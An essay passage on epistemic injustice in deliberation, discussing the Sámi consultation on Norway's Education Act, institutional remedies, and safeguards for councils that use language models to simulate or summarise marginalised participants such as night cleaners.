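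Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, all in Western countries. Taking part raised the score by an average of about 0.11 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. In a study in Uppsala, Sweden, the score improved substantially in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the questionnaires. Group building at the start, such as having participants write their own rules for the discussion, had the biggest influence. Without it, telling participants that their conclusions would directly affect policy may have made their reasoning worse on complex issues.

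A group could still score well while committing the other injustices. If everyone on a panel thinks cleaners exaggerate and ranks the policies accordingly, their wants fit their beliefs. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that subtle domination within a group would lower its score, but the score wouldn't reveal a prejudice that every member already held. The statements also come from existing public debate, so a concept such as the dead hours probably wouldn't appear among them.

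### A consultation without uptake

Good discussion achieves little if officials ignore it. Slaviero studied the consultation on Norway's 2023 Education Act through documents and interviews with employees of the Sámi Parliament, which represented the Sámi. The Sámi Parliament made concrete proposals to help Sámi children learn their languages and cultures. By Slaviero's account, the Ministry of Education included none of these proposals in its public hearings, and the Norwegian Parliament did not consult Sámi representatives in the final stages.

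Earlier, the authorities had not consulted the Sámi on the membership or task of the committee that drafted the law. They had also ignored a request to jointly write guidelines for the consultation. The Sámi Parliament eventually withheld its consent, and the process ended without an agreement.

Officials can understand a proposal, consider it fairly and still reject it, which would not be a failure of uptake. Slaviero interviewed only the Sámi side and doesn't report the ministry's reasons. But leaving all the proposals out of the hearings also kept the wider public from considering them. The Sámi Parliament had the concepts and expertise and took part in the meetings, so the problem looks more like contributory injustice than a lack of concepts.

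A duty to reply might have helped more than better facilitation of the meetings, which would not have put the proposals into the hearings. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that an assembly's decisions don't always bind a government, but the government may need to give reasons for rejecting its recommendations. Such a duty wouldn't make the ministry agree with the Sámi, but if its written reply misdescribed a proposal, everyone could see that it hadn't understood.

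### Training hearers or changing institutions

Fricker hopes that hearers can train themselves to notice when prejudice affects how much they believe someone, and correct for it. Elizabeth Anderson thinks such training does about as much against structural injustice as private charity does against mass poverty. She would change institutions so that they prevent the injustice. For example, an employer can require managers to judge candidates by explicit criteria, give them enough time to do it carefully, and hold them accountable if they discriminate. Rae Langton makes a similar point about school exams, where hiding candidates' names protected girls from biased marking without having to improve the examiners.

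The depot clerks who closed cleaners' complaints as "unfounded" show the strength of Anderson's argument. Training might have made some of them fairer. But a rule that nobody may close a complaint without sending someone to the bus stop would work even with clerks who still thought that cleaners lie, and it would leave a better record for the next council.

But somebody has to write the rule and notice when it fails. A philosopher describes a conference with three women in an audience of thirty. The chairman called on five men and then ended the discussion while one of the women was still waiting. One of the male speakers pointed this out, and for the rest of the day the men took more care not to dominate. A rule about the order of questions could have prevented the problem, but only if someone had foreseen it.

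Missing concepts are even harder to foresee. The clerks' form could include a box for complaints that fit no category, and cleaners could help review those complaints every month. This still requires a clerk who suspects the categories may be wrong. Pottle would also correct the biases of the mass media, which help form people's concepts long before any meeting.

### Safeguards for a machine's estimate

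A council that uses language models can apply Anderson's approach to them, since it can change the procedure without giving the model any virtues. It could start by recruiting cleaners both to write the descriptions that a model uses to simulate them and to check the model's output. This addresses the problem Wang and colleagues found, that models simulate a group's speech as outsiders imagine it.

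Checking can go well on average and still fail a group. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss an experiment in which a model wrote statements on abortion policy and 84% of participants said that the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". They point to the other 16%, and suspect that people would be more critical if more were at stake. If five of a hundred participants were cleaners, all five could be dissatisfied and the result could still be 84%. The council should therefore report approval separately for the groups most affected. Even if everyone approved, the council wouldn't know what a woman had left out because she feared how readers would use it, and readers might still not believe the rest.

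People also need to be able to correct or withdraw their representation. *Habermolt* lets users edit what their agents say, but few did, so it would be safer to count an opinion only after its owner has approved it. If a cleaner withdraws, the council must also stop the model from inventing a replacement that speaks as "a cleaner" without her permission. Correction and withdrawal take time that a night worker may not have, and they protect her from misrepresentation but not from other participants' distrust. Removing the labels that show agents whose answer is whose, as Choi and colleagues did, may reduce some of that distrust.

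To reduce hermeneutical injustice, a deliberation should collect people's concepts before their opinions. Before asking anyone to rate a proposal, the council could ask the cleaners what happens after they miss the last bus and what they call it, then give their definitions to every human participant and every agent. Lazar and Manuali describe Recursive Public, a project that let participants choose priorities for AI policy on Polis before discussing one of them in depth. They also describe a chatbot that interviews people about their values and reduces each conversation to a few of them. That step could easily turn "the dead hours" into "fairness", so the cleaners should also check the list of concepts. The list would reduce contributory injustice if officials had to use it, but it would do little for people who haven't yet worked out what is wrong.

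Finally, the council can report dissent beside consensus, since models' summaries tend to lose uncommon opinions. Lazar and Manuali point out that an uncommon opinion may be a warning from a few people whom a policy would seriously harm. They also mention that when researchers used models to analyse public comments for an American government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Every summary could therefore print the main objections in the objectors' own words, with the number of people who made each one and a link to the rest. Complaints would then be less likely to be lost in a vague statement of consensus, though officials may still disbelieve them. If only one cleaner objected, quoting her may identify her to her employer, so she needs to be able to decide how much the council publishes.

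Lazar and Manuali hold models to a higher standard than human summarizers. An official who distorts a comment can be held responsible, and different officials' errors may partly cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same error in thousands of consultations.

### Replacing participants with simulations

Some scholars of deliberation who tried simulations with GPT-4o recommend them only as a supplement to human discussion. They would use simulations to train facilitators, for instance, or to give a health official, within minutes of an emergency, a draft that real communities could criticize over the next three days. They oppose letting simulations decide policy, because citizens would have to defer blindly to a computer program. They also warn that people who don't take part in deliberation miss its benefits, such as learning about the issue and gaining confidence in politics.

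The line between supplementing human deliberation and replacing it isn't always clear. The same scholars suggest that a town without money for a mini-public might use a simulation instead, and that simulated participants could add missing viewpoints to a human discussion when little is at stake. They insist that simulation mustn't replace efforts to involve marginalized people. But a town is most likely to lack the money to find, pay and accommodate those people.

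Lazar and Manuali argue more broadly that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, partly because people who lose would have less reason to accept the result. A resident who loses a majority vote can see how it happened. If a model produces the decision from everyone's opinions, she can't inspect how it did so, a second run might give a different answer, and somebody may have manipulated it.

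Lazar and Manuali also object that a representative built from someone's survey answers treats her preferences as fixed. Repeated interviews could update it, but she and the people she disagrees with still wouldn't meet and change each other's minds, a process Lazar and Manuali consider valuable in itself. They would rather use models to help people find, translate and simplify information, so that citizens can argue better among themselves.

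Their survey of projects dates from mid-2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so their doubts about performance carry less weight now. The argument about losers doesn't depend on performance. It is strongest against a model that makes the decision, and weaker where a model drafts a proposal and people vote on it. An open vote can still go against the cleaners every time, but they would at least know who had outvoted them and could try to change those people's minds.

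Simulating someone instead of hearing her can silence her if it makes her less likely to be heard. A council that consults thirty residents hasn't silenced the rest. But suppose the council could easily ask the cleaners and consults simulated "cleaner" agents instead. When a real cleaner objects, an official replies that the council has already heard from cleaners. The council is then treating her as if it can predict her views and she has nothing to add, which comes close to what Dotson calls testimonial quieting. This is true even if the prediction was accurate, because she might have changed her mind, explained something new or challenged the question. The council would not wrong her in this way if it used the simulation only to prepare better questions for her.

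The best argument for simulation is that some affected people can't attend. They may be in hospital or prison, or afraid of their employer, and a rough simulation of their views might be better than leaving those views out. Often, though, people can't attend because of how the organizers have arranged the meetings. Slaviero recommends paying participants, scheduling meetings when they can come and letting them use their own language. The council could also telephone cleaners during a night shift, or accept a statement through their union.

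Nobody can consult small children or residents not yet born in this way, so simulating them doesn't replace hearing them. A human guardian could speak for them instead, and others could question her and hold her responsible for what she said. If an adult is too ill to take part this month, the council could use a simulated contribution, provided it labelled the contribution clearly, gave it no vote and agreed to reopen the question once she was well enough to speak for herself.
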